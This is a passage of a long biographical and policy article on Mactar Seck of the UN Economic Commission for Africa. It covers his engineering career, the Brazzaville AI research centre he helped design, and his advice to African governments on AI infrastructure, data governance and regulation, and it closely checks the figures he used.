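# Mactar Seck on AI strategy and governance for African states

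## From Senegalese telecoms to the UN Economic Commission for Africa

Mactar Seck is a Senegalese telecommunications engineer who led technology and innovation work at the UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA), which advises African governments on economic and social policy from Addis Ababa. At ECA he helped design an AI research centre near Brazzaville, advised governments on national AI strategies, and took part in Africa-wide and UN talks on governing AI. He left ECA in 2026 and gave a farewell lecture there that May.

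Seck's views on AI matter mainly because of the office he held. ECA cannot oblige any government to act, but it gives technical help to states that are often writing their first rules on AI. It also supplies ideas to the African Union (AU), the separate political union of African states, which adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. A section chief at ECA cannot make decisions for Senegal or Kenya, but he has some say over which proposals reach their ministers. Most of Seck's public record consists of interviews, speeches and quotations in ECA press releases, so it is hard to separate his opinions from ECA's, and harder to trace a government's later actions to either.

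### What ECA is and how it works

The UN's Economic and Social Council established ECA in 1958 as one of five regional commissions, according to ECA's *About US* page. It has 54 member states. ECA is part of the UN Secretariat, so its staff are UN civil servants, and its head holds the rank of UN under-secretary-general. Besides its headquarters, it has a training institute in Dakar and offices in Yaoundé, Niamey, Rabat, Lusaka and Kigali, each serving one region of Africa.

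The AU is also based in Addis Ababa, and outsiders easily confuse it with ECA. African states founded its predecessor, the Organization of African Unity, in 1963, and the AU replaced it in 2002. The AU has 55 members, one more than ECA, because it admits the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, which is not a UN member. The important difference here is their authority. African heads of state sit in the AU's assembly and adopt treaties and strategies in their own name. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while a strategy, including the one on AI, expresses a collective political decision that each state is free to carry out or not. An ECA paper doesn't have even that political backing until governments choose to give it.

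ECA divides its work into three functions: convening ministers and other parties to agree on policy frameworks, standards and action plans; doing research; and advising individual countries when their governments ask, which it calls "demand-based" work. In practice, this means studies, model policies that a ministry can copy or adapt, training for officials, and meetings at which ministers make commitments in front of one another.

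The African Information Society Initiative, a framework for bringing information technology into African development, is a good example from well before the AI period. African ministers of planning and economic development adopted it in 1996 and heads of state later endorsed it, according to a profile of ECA published by Tudor Rose. Countries then wrote national plans under it. *Statement by Mr. Abdoulie Janneh, Executive Secretary*, which Janneh delivered as ECA's head at the UN's information society summit in Tunis in 2005, describes this stage, with countries drawing up their own visions tied to national development goals while ECA supports them and helps regional blocs align their rules. ECA could not compel anyone at any stage, but it could make one template the obvious starting point, and a ministry with few specialists may well keep most of a template it receives.

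*The ECA is laying the foundations for an African digital economy* (Seck, 2024), an interview with the journal *Global Africa*, includes Seck's description of ECA's relationship with the AU. "In a sense, we are a think tank," he told the two interviewers, explaining that ECA had initiated or strongly supported many of the policies that the AU adopts. His account is believable and fits the research function that ECA claims for itself, but he did not say which policies ECA had initiated and which it had only supported. He named the African Continental Free Trade Area and digital transformation as fields in which ECA was involved, without giving further detail. He also tended to credit ECA generously. Later in the interview, he said that it had created Africa's regional economic communities, blocs such as the Economic Community of West African States. ECA did encourage regional groupings, but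 the member states founded these blocs by treaty.

### Engineer, innovator, regulator

Seck began in signal processing. He did his doctoral research with TDF-C2R, a broadcasting and radio research centre in the France Telecom group, and defended his thesis at the University of Metz, in eastern France, on 10 December 1993. *Conception et réalisation d'une machine parallèle de codage d'images à bas débit* (the design and construction of a parallel machine for coding images at low bit rates; Seck, 1993) deals with sending pictures over a slow line. A black-and-white image of 512 by 512 pixels took up 256 kilobytes and needed 32 seconds to arrive over one channel of ISDN, the digital telephone service of the time.

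Seck wanted to build a cheap prototype that would transmit still images of modest quality over a very slow channel. He set out to improve a coding method that TDF-C2R had developed. The method first converts the pixels into frequency components with a discrete cosine transform. The machine then uses vector quantisation, matching each group of these numbers to the closest entry in a stored dictionary and sending only that entry's address. The receiver looks up the address in its own copy of the dictionary. Huffman coding shortens the message further by giving the most common symbols the fewest bits. These steps require a lot of repetitive arithmetic, so Seck spread the work over a network of transputers, processors designed to run in parallel and exchange data, and built special circuit boards for the slowest steps.

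He has since said that he received a European patent for an image-compression system. His thesis lists two patent applications covering the devices, one filed in the name of TDF, the centre's parent company, and another, still in preparation, for a vector quantiser that works bit by bit. The European Patent Office's *Method and device for vectorial quantification of a digital signal* (1995) closely matches the second. It covers a circuit that compares an incoming vector with many dictionary entries at once, starting from the least significant bit, and eliminates candidates until one remains. That invention has a granted French patent and a European application, but no European patent. The entry names no inventor, so the link to Seck depends on the resemblance to his thesis. He may have been using "European patent" loosely, or he may have meant the other filing.

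Seck's thesis is about parallel computing and sending images through a narrow channel. His industrial supervisor ran TDF-C2R's laboratory for digital electronics and neural networks, and Seck briefly covered neural networks in his survey of quantiser hardware, but it would be a stretch to call any of this an early AI career.

After France, Seck joined Sonatel, Senegal's national telecoms operator. ICANNWiki's *Mactar Seck*, a profile in an online encyclopedia of internet governance, lists him as a researcher there in 1994 and 1995, then as head of forecasting and innovation, and as head of teleservices from 1996 to 1998. The page's edit history traces these dates to a speaker biography for a 2000 conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Speakers usually write these biographies themselves, so the dates probably came from Seck.

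Seck says he won the Senegalese president's Grand Prix for science and innovation in 1996. He repeated this in his 2025 speaker profile for the Africa Internet Governance Forum (AfIGF), which also lists him as a member of Senegal's academy of science and technology. Both honours are self-reported, though plausible given his record at that date.

He moved from engineering towards policy in 1998, when he became executive secretary of the Conseil Supérieur de l'Industrie, Senegal's high council for industry. The council was then very new or still forming. In October 1997, Ndiaye and Ndiaye (1997), consultants for the UN's industrial development agency, were still setting out principles for establishing it as a place where the state and private companies could consult each other on industrial policy. Seck later did much the same work at ECA, for governments instead of firms.

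Seck then moved to the telecoms regulator. A law of December 2001 opened Senegal's telecoms market to competition, and the government set up the Agence de Régulation des Télécommunications to keep that competition fair. Seck lists himself as its director-general, and a letter dated 13 September 2002 provides independent evidence that he held the post. He signed it as director-general when he nominated a colleague for an ITU board, and Yoshio Utsumi, then the ITU's secretary-general, forwarded it to an ITU conference (Utsumi, 2002, *Candidacy for the Post of Member of the Radio Regulations Board*). Seck was thus among the first people to run the agency, which supervised companies including Sonatel, his former employer.

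### Two decades at ECA

The best estimate is that Seck joined ECA between late 2002 and early 2006. The letter places him still in Dakar in September 2002. In 2026 ECA said that his farewell marked the end of "more than two decades of distinguished service" to Africa's digital transformation. If that means service at ECA, he arrived no later than the first months of 2006, but the phrase could include earlier work. ICANNWiki lists him at a workshop on the information society in May 2006 in Rwanda, where ECA has its office for Eastern Africa, which is consistent with his having joined by early 2006 but does not prove it. He was connected with ECA before he worked there, since the biography of 2000 already listed him on the board of its African Development Forum.

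His first known position was economic affairs officer in the Eastern Africa office, a professional grade well below section chief. The meetings he attended included a study tour on transport and trade in Dar es Salaam in 2010 and a session of the East African Community's task force on cyber laws in Mombasa in March 2011. By December 2016 he had moved to ECA's New Technologies and Innovation Section, still as an economic affairs officer. According to that month's meeting report, ECA (2016), he presented the annual review of what African states had done to carry out the decisions of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN summit of 2003 and 2005 on access to and use of digital technology.

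By November 2023 Seck was a section chief at ECA. That month the Africa ICT Alliance (AfICTA), an industry association, named him one of its Africa ICT Champions. AfICTA announced three recipients in *Dr. Mactar Seck, Chief of Section, UNECA, Mr. Kashifu Abdulahi Inuwa* (2023), including its own national coordinator. It presented the prize to Seck at the internet governance forum in Addis Ababa, and ECA later listed AfICTA's founder, Jimson Olufuye, as a discussant on the programme of Seck's farewell lecture. The award shows Seck's standing among people who worked with him, but it is weaker evidence of what his advice achieved.

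His section changed names several times, so the same job appears under different titles. In 2023 and 2024 it was the Technology and Innovation Section. In his *Foreword from the Director*, written before the UN summit of September 2024, Seck reported that African ministers had backed a new technology division at ECA by 2025, with separate sections for digital transformation, for science, technology and innovation, and for innovation. By March 2025 he was "Chief Emerging and Frontier Technologies", the title given in ECA's *Africa* (2025), a press release on taxing the telecoms and computing sector. When he left, his unit was the Emerging and Frontier Technologies, Innovation and Digital Transformation Section, so at least two of the three planned sections seem to have been combined. Conference organisers kept using versions of the older title through 2025.

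He also coordinated ECA's Digital Centre of Excellence, which covers digital identity, digital trade and the digital economy. He was ECA's contact person for WSIS and for the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on how to run the internet.

Much of this work concerned identity. In the foreword, Seck wrote that 470 million Africans had no identity document and argued that they therefore could not get health care, schooling or financial services. He favoured digital public infrastructure as the remedy, meaning the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which other services run. ECA was preparing a blueprint for such systems with the AU, the ITU and two UN offices. Seck also wrote that a dollar spent on this infrastructure can return 32 dollars, but he gave no source or method, so the figure is better read as advocacy than as an estimate.

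On trade, the job was to make payment and identity systems work across borders, so that the continental free trade area could operate online as well as at customs posts. Governments were also asking ECA how to collect more tax from telecoms companies and digital payments without stifling them, and Seck raised the question with African finance ministers in March 2025.

Seck's remit also included cybersecurity. He told *Global Africa* that cybercrime "represents 10% of Africa's GDP". The continent's output is somewhat under three trillion dollars a year, so the losses would come to well over 200 billion. In the same interview, he put the value of Africa's digital economy at 180 billion dollars by 2025. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the first includes a great deal that happens offline.

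AI became one more part of this work. ECA had set up the Brazzaville centre by 2022, yet the 2024 foreword still lists AI alongside open-source software, coding, robotics and Web 3.0, all presented as ways to train young Africans. When the *Global Africa* interviewers asked a few months later what ECA was doing to strengthen the digital economy, Seck began with connectivity, saying that 38 per cent of Africans were online, and 25 per cent in rural areas. He then discussed common rules across countries and network security, and reached AI only when he came to education and innovation. Even in ECA's eleven-line list of his achievements at his farewell, AI governance shares a line with data governance and fintech.

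So he came to AI as a development official with an engineer's training, and saw it as the newest technology to run on networks that most Africans could not yet use. His views on skills and digital sovereignty (a state's control over the data and technology it depends on) grew out of the same work. He also continued his earlier work. MWC Kigali's *Mactar Seck* page listed him for a ministerial session on fiscal policy at the mobile industry's conference in Rwanda in October 2025, a few months before he left.

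## The AI research centre in Brazzaville, 2021 to 2026

The African Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (ARCAI) is the AI project that ECA linked most directly to Seck. It is an unusually good way to check what his work produced, because a research centre should have rooms, computers, staff and students, while advice to a ministry leaves few traces. The Congolese government uses the French acronym CARIA, and most news of the centre since 2022 appears under that name.

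### Why Congo?

ECA, the ITU and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) signed the centre's founding agreement on 3 March 2021, according to Research Professional News' *Three UN agencies praise country's 'progressive' university environment*. Two days earlier, while the three agencies were preparing the centre, ECA (2021) published an interview with Seck, whom it called "a key player in the design of this project".

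When ECA's interviewer asked why the Republic of the Congo was chosen, Seck first cited ECA's "special relations" with the country, particularly an information platform on health and economic measures against COVID-19. He also praised the government's handling of the pandemic, a "progressive university environment" and the vision of President Denis Sassou Nguesso. He named no other candidates to compare Congo with, and gave no figures on researchers, electricity or internet access. His answer described a willing host that ECA already knew, which is a reasonable basis for a UN project but gives AI researchers little reason to move there.

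He promised that the centre would "serve the whole of Africa" and help with "some ethical issues around AI", though he didn't say which. It would work closely with Congo's neighbours, then with the rest of the continent, and seek partnerships with major AI research centres elsewhere. ECA had not yet written the work programme or chosen the research areas.

Seck also forecast that the AI economy would grow by 33 per cent worldwide over the next five years, and that AI could generate up to 4.3 billion dollars for Africa in the same period. He named no source for either figure, and their origin remains unknown. Growth of 33 per cent over five years is only about 6 per cent a year, which would be slow for almost any young technology. He may have been quoting an annual rate, which would roughly quadruple the AI economy in five years.

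The second figure is hard to reconcile with what ECA has published since. ECA's *From innovation to impact* (2025), a press release on AI in finance, gives an estimate for Africa of 1.5 trillion dollars by 2030, about 350 times as much. ECA credits the consultancy PwC with that estimate and with a worldwide total of 15.7 trillion, which ECA had already used without attribution when it introduced Seck's interview. The two African figures probably measure different things. Seck spoke of what "the sector" could generate, which might mean sales of AI products, while the larger figure covers value created across the whole economy. His five-year period ended in March 2026, but his forecast can't be checked without knowing what it measured.

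### From workshop to opening

Planning took less than a year. Léon Juste Ibombo, Congo's minister of posts, telecommunications and the digital economy, opened a five-day review in Brazzaville on 2 August 2021 and asked the experts for a clear roadmap. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that they hoped to start the first online course in early 2022 and to have premises ready by then. Edith Delphine Emmanuel, the minister of higher education, said that Africans made up less than 3 per cent of the world's researchers and that the centre would strengthen African research and bring more women into it.

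A second workshop, from 9 to 11 November, approved almost everything put before it. ECA (2021) listed the results:

- a strategy for founding the centre, and another for its partnerships
- the modules and platform for an online course, due to start in January 2022
- a draft curriculum for a master's degree in AI and data science
- short- and long-term plans, and procedures for constructing a building

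The master's programme was to train specialists in programming, automatic data analysis and the design of intelligent information systems. Seck, whom ECA still described as an economic affairs officer, said the centre would study the "legal, ethical, economic and societal implications" of AI as well as develop tools, products and services. This expanded on his earlier remark about ethics, though none of the listed documents is specifically about ethics.

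ECA listed the attendees as Congolese officials, its own experts, partner organisations, local experts, civil society groups and journalists. It mentioned no other African government, although the centre was meant to serve the continent. The approvals therefore came from a working group around ECA and the host country, and they committed no other state to sending students or money.

Anatole Collinet Makosso, Congo's prime minister, inaugurated ARCAI on 24 February 2022 with Vera Songwe, then ECA's executive secretary. The centre set up at Denis Sassou Nguesso University in Kintélé, a northern suburb of Brazzaville, instead of waiting for its own building. The day before the inauguration, ECA (2022) named UNESCO and the Jack Ma Foundation, the charity of Alibaba's Chinese founder, as partners alongside UNIDO and the ITU. ECA said it and its partners were funding the centre but gave no amounts.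 One of the centre's aims was to "ensure Africa's ownership of modern tools of digital management".

At the ceremony, Songwe warned that the government urgently needed to provide fast, affordable and reliable broadband (ECA, 2022). Her concern was justified, since the centre's first product was an online course.

The Congolese authorities planned at least six research projects for the academic year 2022-23, according to Voice of Nigeria's *Congo launches first Artificial Intelligence research centre*. The article lists them as neural networks, computer vision, machine learning, virtual and augmented reality, natural language processing and robotics. These are whole research fields, and some contain others (most modern computer vision is machine learning with neural networks). The list doesn't include the question, team or data that each project would need.

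Seck gave more detail in an interview with the French broadcaster franceinfo, quoted in ActuIA's *Congo*. He said that ECA had developed course content for bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees, which the university and the centre would teach "from next year". An e-learning platform could take 10,000 students at once, and the online courses had already begun. The centre would also teach companies and governments in person. Research on agriculture, health, industry and the environment would start that month, once high-performance computers arrived. He expected researchers from every continent, and said that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and companies such as Google might become partners.

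His account corrects ECA's publicity. On 23 February ECA had described the master's degree as "available" at the centre, but Seck put the degree programme a year away, and the machines needed for research had not arrived. The figure of 10,000 students was the capacity of a website, not enrolment.

The same article includes criticism from Julie Owono, then head of the campaign group Internet Without Borders. She shared Songwe's worry about access, saying that a gigabyte of data cost Africans 5 per cent of their monthly budget, against an ITU benchmark of 2 per cent. She also said she had read a great many announcements and asked instead for "real resources" for research, engineers and mathematics teaching. She was speaking about African technology projects in general, but her complaint fits the next four years of ARCAI's history fairly well.

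### Was it Africa's first?

Seck had called the centre "the first initiative of this kind on the African continent", and ECA went further at the opening, describing it as "the very first in Africa". ECA's claim is literally wrong, because Google had opened an AI research laboratory in Accra in April 2019, nearly three years earlier. The news agency AFP called that laboratory the first of its kind in Africa too (Mensah, 2019, *Google takes on 'Africa's challenges' with first AI centre in Ghana*). Google dates the launch to 2018. Its Accra team later used machine learning to map buildings from satellite images, quadrupling the number of African buildings on Google Maps to more than 250 million.

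IBM also had two research centres in Africa, according to Hao (2019) in *L'avenir de la recherche sur l'Intelligence Artificielle est en Afrique*, an article on the continent's machine-learning researchers. ARCAI may not have been the first even among centres without a corporate owner, since ActuIA noted at the time that Rwanda had recently inaugurated its own AI centre.

ARCAI may well be the first AI research centre that a UN body founded with an African state to serve the whole continent, and the phrase "of this kind" allows for that narrower claim. That would be a real distinction, but one of sponsorship and mandate. Google's laboratory was ahead in research, having started earlier and produced results.

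### What exists now

Neither ECA nor the Congolese government appears to have published enrolment or graduation figures, a staff list, a budget or an equipment inventory for the centre. No research paper from the centre has been found in French or English. ECA's project page for ARCAI lists a single key result, the official launch in the presence of the prime minister. The objectives on that page include a fundraising plan with a pan-African AI fund, which suggests that long-term funding was still unresolved after the opening.

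The centre shows some signs of activity. Its president, Eric Armel Ndoumba, is a network engineer who spent nine years at AT&T Mobility in Atlanta. In an undated Africa On Air video, *Eric Armel N'Doumba, President of the African Centre for Research*, he presents four training programmes for people ranging from primary school pupils to company employees. In August 2025 he spoke at the Congolese meeting of Deep Learning Indaba, a network of African machine-learning researchers. The meeting's programme lists him as the centre's coordinator. Of the twelve listed speakers, he is the only one from ARCAI. A working research group would probably have sent more people to a two-day AI meeting in its own country, though other staff may have presented posters.

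Ndoumba is also telecommunications adviser to Ibombo, the digital minister. His Sessionize speaker profile, *Eric Armel Ndoumba*, lists both titles and describes him as leading "the project" of the centre, although the centre has already opened. His two roles put ARCAI very close to one national ministry. Seck had promised an African centre, and the usual way to make it one would be a board with members from several states, but there is no public evidence of such a board.

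So fairly little has been delivered: the strategy and course documents, premises at the university, an inauguration and a president. The online courses probably count too, based on statements by Seck and Ndoumba. It is not known whether the centre got its computers or its building, whether any student has taken the master's degree, or whether the six projects began. Poor publicity could explain some of these gaps, because a small centre may teach for years without issuing statistics, but research is hard to do without producing publications.

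In October 2025, ECA held its conference on AI in finance in Brazzaville, partly because the city hosts the centre, which ECA still called "a flagship institution", but it reported no results from the centre. News of another Brazzaville conference, on AI in higher education, which Emmanuel closed on 4 December 2026, did not mention the centre. According to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), the participants called for better connectivity, digital training for teachers, and public and private money. The newspaper's summary may have left out discussion of the centre, but ARCAI's founders, including Emmanuel, had set out to meet these same needs five years before.

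### Chinese and Russian partners

From 2024, news about ARCAI mostly concerns new partners. The Congolese ministry led the talks with them, and nothing connects Seck personally to those talks. In March 2025 the ministry met the promoter of Give1Project, a scheme to train 25,000 young Africans in digital skills with support from the UN Development Programme, Microsoft and France. *Congo to Join AI Skills Training Program to Boost Digital Transformation* (Quenum, 2025) reports that ARCAI was to take part.

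In September 2025, at a forum in Xiamen of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Ibombo said that the centre would have a joint AI laboratory with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The partners also planned research facilities, exchanges and training, and AI tools for health, education, farming and cities. TechAfrica News' *Congo Showcases Digital Infrastructure Gains and AI Ambitions in Xiamen* (2025) reported this as the "creation" of the centre, three and a half years after the prime minister had opened it. The reporter may not have known the history, or the ministry may have been presenting the centre as new because the first version had produced little. There is no sign yet that the laboratory has opened.

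On the same trip, Ibombo signed a memorandum with Genew Technologies, a Chinese company, that included AI training. Kassouwi (2025) noted in *Congo Signs Deal With China's Genew Technologies to Boost Digital Economy* that the government did not specify any projects. Kassouwi gave more detail on Congo's main digital programme, which has a 100-million-dollar World Bank loan and about 49 million from the European Investment Bank. The World Bank expected it to bring 3G coverage to another 404,000 people. The programme partly meets Songwe's request for broadband, and it has public figures of a kind that ARCAI lacks.

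Russia's involvement goes back at least to December 2024, when researchers from the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, visited Congo. An ECA research consultant travelled with them, according to HSE's *Center's Delegation visited the Republic of the Congo*, so ECA had some part in the contact. In May 2025 an HSE researcher returned with a delegation from Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and School 21, Sberbank's programming school. HSE's *Working visit of the Deputy Director of the Center for African Studies* records meetings with Ibombo and Ndoumba.

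By April 2026 the two governments were discussing how to finance phases 3 and 4 of the centre. TechAfrica News' *Congo and Russia Strengthen Digital and AI Cooperation During High-Level Meeting* (2026) describes a Russian commitment to fund them by converting debt, with Sberbank involved. In such a conversion, the creditor usually gives up some of what it is owed, and the debtor spends an agreed sum on projects both sides have approved. Ibombo said Congo had submitted all the documents. Technical and administrative validation was still to come, and no money had moved. The two sides did not disclose the amount or which debt they would convert, and it is unclear what phases 1 and 2 consisted of.

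School 21's programme at ARCAI depends on that money. A memorandum with HSE needed a three-year action plan that nobody had yet written. The ministry presented only the centre's entry into an international AI Alliance as complete, and the benefits of joining, such as joint research, had yet to come.

### Who would own it?

Congo has obvious reasons to favour a debt conversion, since its government is heavily indebted and has little cash for high-performance computers. Its public debt was about 91 per cent of GDP in 2025, against an average of 52 per cent for its regional bloc, according to IMF figures published by the French treasury, DG Trésor. DG Trésor's *Afrique centrale* (2026) reported that the country formally asked the IMF for a new programme in May 2026.

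The arrangement fits poorly with ECA's aim of African ownership and with the digital sovereignty that Seck later urged on governments, but foreign funding alone doesn't make it incompatible with them. ARCAI never had African funding, since ECA and its partners, including a Chinese billionaire's foundation, paid for it from the start. A conversion is better than a grant in one respect, because Congo would be spending money it would otherwise have owed abroad. The harder problem is control over what the money buys. School 21 belongs to Sberbank, so the creditor's bank would bring its own teaching programme into the centre. If the Chinese laboratory also went ahead, much of ARCAI's teaching and equipment could come from two foreign states with their own standards and suppliers.

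Ibombo answers that Congo should have many partners, and that it wants to build technology with them and adapt it to local needs, not just adopt it. At Xiamen he named the BRICS AI centre, the Smart Africa Alliance (a grouping of African states) and Italy's AI hub in Rome. As a guest at the Rome launch that June, he said AI was relevant to Africa only if it was "decentralized, accessible, and based on our development priorities". *DRC Selected as Key Partner in Italy's Artificial Intelligence Plan for Africa* (Onyeagoro, 2025) includes the quotation, though its headline wrongly names the neighbouring DRC instead of the Republic of the Congo. He also presents ARCAI as a catalyst for cooperation among developing countries, as Njoya reported from Algiers in *Congo Highlights AI Ambitions at Startup Conference* (2024).

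Having several partners can protect a centre. USAID, one of the partners Seck hoped for in 2022, closed in 2025, and a centre that had relied on it would have been in trouble. A ministry with several offers can also refuse a bad one. But the centre needs enough staff and money of its own to choose between offers and to carry on when a partner leaves, and ARCAI has not shown that it has either. One partner can also deter another. The United States and the European Union sanctioned Sberbank in 2022, which could make American companies wary of a centre that the bank helps to finance.

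In a study of Congo's foreign relations, Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, describes the country's debt and energy sector as moving from diversified partnerships to "multi-dépendance", or dependence on several powers at once. The study is not about AI, but the description would fit ARCAI if its partners chose the courses, supplied the machines and held the data. The contracts would show whether they do, but neither the Chinese nor the Russian terms are public.

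## What Seck told African governments to do, 2024 and 2025

ARCAI's uncertain equipment and funding are a small example of the problem Seck described to African governments in 2024 and 2025. He wanted them to build the foundations for AI before expecting much from it, starting with electricity, then internet access and local data centres, then skills. He also called for common rules across borders and private investment at every stage. He wanted Africa eventually to produce technology as well as consume it. He made this argument most fully in two interviews, first with *Global Africa* in late 2024 and then at the GITEX Africa technology fair. Benamara (2025) summarised the second in *Electricity, Infrastructure, and Inclusion*.

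### From electricity to making technology

Seck said at GITEX that "everything starts with electricity", because neither AI nor data centres can run without a reliable supply. He wanted governments to develop solar, wind, hydrogen and even nuclear energy, and he wanted countries with more power to share it with their neighbours, as Nigeria does in West Africa. Nigeria is a weaker example than he suggested, because more people live without electricity there than in any other country. Its exports show that African states can trade power, but not that they have a surplus.

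ECA's later *Economic Report on Africa 2026* (2026), its flagship economic study, instead recommends financing data centres and power generation together. A data centre uses so much electricity that its owner can commit to buying a new power plant's output, which makes the plant easier to finance. On this view, a government does not have to solve its power shortage before attracting a data centre.

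In June 2025, at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Norway, Seck said that the share of Africans online had risen from 37 to 38 per cent in a year, which he called "unacceptable". The transcript, IGF's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025), does not name the ECA speaker, but Digital Watch's summary of the same forum (2025) identifies him as Seck. He blamed high prices, poor digital literacy, weak policy and too little private involvement. The gap in access between men and women was also growing. Six months earlier, at the IGF in Riyadh, he had said that it widened from 10 to 13 percentage points in a year, according to IGF's *Award Event 78 Digital Governance in Africa* (2024).

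His most specific remedy was tax reform. ECA built an online calculator with tax data from 54 countries, which lets a finance ministry try different rates on the telecoms and computing sector. Seck said better-designed taxes would increase broadband use, employment and eventually government revenue, because more people online means more economic activity to tax. His reasoning holds where high taxes keep people offline, but the gain depends on how many new customers a lower price would attract, and he gave no results from any country.

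He also wanted data centres in Africa, since companies and governments keep only a small fraction of the continent's data there. Private companies would build much of this infrastructure, and governments would attract them with clear policy. Common rules on payments, cybersecurity and shared infrastructure would give African firms a larger market. Seck counted about 130 digital payment systems on the continent, many of which can't exchange money with one another.

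Seck argued that, with training, Africans could go from buying technology to making it. He cited Nigeria's film industry and newer creative businesses in Ghana, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Morocco as signs of what was possible. Nigerian film-makers could start with cheap cameras and a local audience. AI companies can start in a similar way if they adapt existing models, but training a large model from scratch takes far more money and computing power.

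In Riyadh, Namibia's information minister told Seck that strategies without costed plans and budgets were "all talk". Seck agreed, and the following June he pressed others about funding. After one panellist described at length how donors fund digital public infrastructure, Seck joked that the panellist still hadn't told them where to find the money, according to IGF's *Open Forum 5 Bridging Digital Divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025). A youth representative at another session that week put the cost of closing Africa's digital divide at 100 billion dollars. In its 2026 report, ECA called on countries to raise more capital in their own markets, according to Semafor's *Africa 'needs capital' to reap AI boom* (2026). That would reduce their dependence on donors, but it is hard for governments that already spend heavily on debt.

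### How good are his figures?

Seck repeated a small set of statistics at almost every appearance, usually without a source. The 38 per cent figure is reliable and matches the ITU's estimate for 2024, although the ITU's Africa region leaves out Egypt, Morocco and several other Arab states. The ITU's estimate for 2025 was slightly lower, at 36 per cent, most likely because it had revised its data. For rural areas, Seck said 25 per cent to *Global Africa*, 28 per cent in Riyadh and 23 per cent at GITEX, all within about six months. The last matches the ITU's figure for 2024. He dated the starting point of 2.6 per cent to 2000 in the *Global Africa* interview and to 2005, the more likely date, in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #29 Multistakeholder Engagement in Africa's WSIS+20 Review* (2025).

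Benamara quotes Seck as saying that "around 500 billion people" in Africa have no legal identification. Seck meant 500 million, the number he gave at both IGF meetings, which is close to the 470 million in his 2024 foreword.

Seck's figure of 180 billion dollars for the digital economy appears to be a 2020 forecast for 2025, not a measurement. The forecast came from Google and the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group. An ECA researcher at Seck's Riyadh session equated the figure with 5.2 per cent of Africa's GDP, which implies a total economy of about 3.5 trillion dollars. That is well above the actual size, so the forecasters probably expected faster growth than Africa achieved.

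His claim that cybercrime costs 10 per cent of Africa's GDP is almost certainly wrong. ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, uses the same number more cautiously, as an upper limit from "some estimates". The number probably comes from a 2021 INTERPOL assessment, which cited a finding by Serianu, a Kenyan security company, that cybercrime had reduced African GDP by more than 10 per cent, at a cost of 4.12 billion dollars. These two numbers can't both be right, because 4.12 billion dollars is only about 0.15 per cent of the continent's GDP. Le360 Afrique, a news site, reports losses of more than 3.5 billion dollars from cyber incidents from 2019 to 2025. Many victims never report a crime, but more than 99 per cent of the losses would have to be unreported for Seck's figure to be right.

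His worry about cybercrime in general was better founded. INTERPOL (2026) found that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa, while laws remained fragmented and few police forces were ready to deal with it.

Seck and ECA have given different versions of his figure for Africa's young population. He told *Global Africa* that Africans would make up 42 per cent of the world's people under 35 by 2050. In June 2025 he said that 40 per cent of Africa's population would be young by then. ECA's *Draft ministerial statement* (2026), prepared for African finance ministers, gives 42 per cent as Africa's share of the world's young people today, which is far too high. UN projections give Africa a little over a third of the world's 15- to 24-year-olds in 2050. His general point still holds, since no other region's young population will grow as much.

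### Regulation, ethics and data

Seck warned governments against rules strict enough to block new products in AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology, but in Riyadh he also said that AI needed "sound regulation" and that Africa would not promote innovation without it. The two positions are compatible, because a bank may refuse to buy an AI system for credit decisions if nobody knows who is liable for its mistakes, and a small company may fail if it has to wait two years for approval. But Seck never said which rules he considered too strict, so a minister could have used his advice to support either a fairly demanding law or almost no law at all. On AI ethics, he said only that governments needed to look at the issue.

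Seck had more to say about data governance, the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, store, share and use data. He called data the "new oil" and argued that managing it well would create jobs and protect the continent's sovereignty. He complained that only 14 countries had ratified the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection more than a decade after its adoption. So he wanted light rules for new technology and firmer ones for the data it uses, which is hard to do because a law on personal data also applies to most AI products.

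The comparison with oil also has a weakness, because it treats data as a national resource when much of it describes particular people. A patient may object to a company using her medical records even if the deal would create jobs in her country. Seck mostly defended data governance on grounds of value and state control, and said much less about the individual's right to refuse.

Other African experts put more weight on protection. In UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, also Senegalese, warned that foreign companies could colonise the continent again if they kept using its data without involving local people. In ECA's *Africa needs effective policies and infrastructure to prosper from artificial intelligence* (2024), Sandra Makumbirofa, an economist at the think tank Research ICT Africa, told the panel that foreign models are biased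 because developers train them with too little African data, so they work less well for Africans.

AI companies pay people in Africa low wages to process data and help train models, often by labelling images or sorting harmful text. The moderator raised this concern in IGF's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). It is a serious objection to Seck's programme, because electricity, data centres and light regulation could bring in more of these jobs without improving them. Improving them would require labour law, which Seck did not discuss.

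Kojo Boakye of Meta and Wakabi Wairagala of CIPESA, an African digital rights group, had the same disagreement in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance*. Boakye asked for harmonised laws and warned against over-regulation, while Wairagala wanted privacy protection and independent oversight. Seck's programme is compatible with both positions until a regulator wants to forbid a profitable use of data, and he did not say which should prevail in that case.

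Seck does not appear to have directly answered the criticism about bias or low-paid data work. He came closest when he told *Global Africa* that ECA was helping countries write the rules they needed "to protect themselves", and mentioned Origin, an ECA programme that encourages universities to find African solutions to African problems. The 2026 draft statement is more specific, calling for independent data protection authorities and for governments to enforce their data laws as well as pass them.

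### Digital sovereignty by 2030?

The jurist Ibrahima Kane and the political scientist Mame-Penda Ba, who interviewed Seck for *Global Africa*, asked him how African states could claim sovereignty when they could not produce the infrastructure central to the digital economy.

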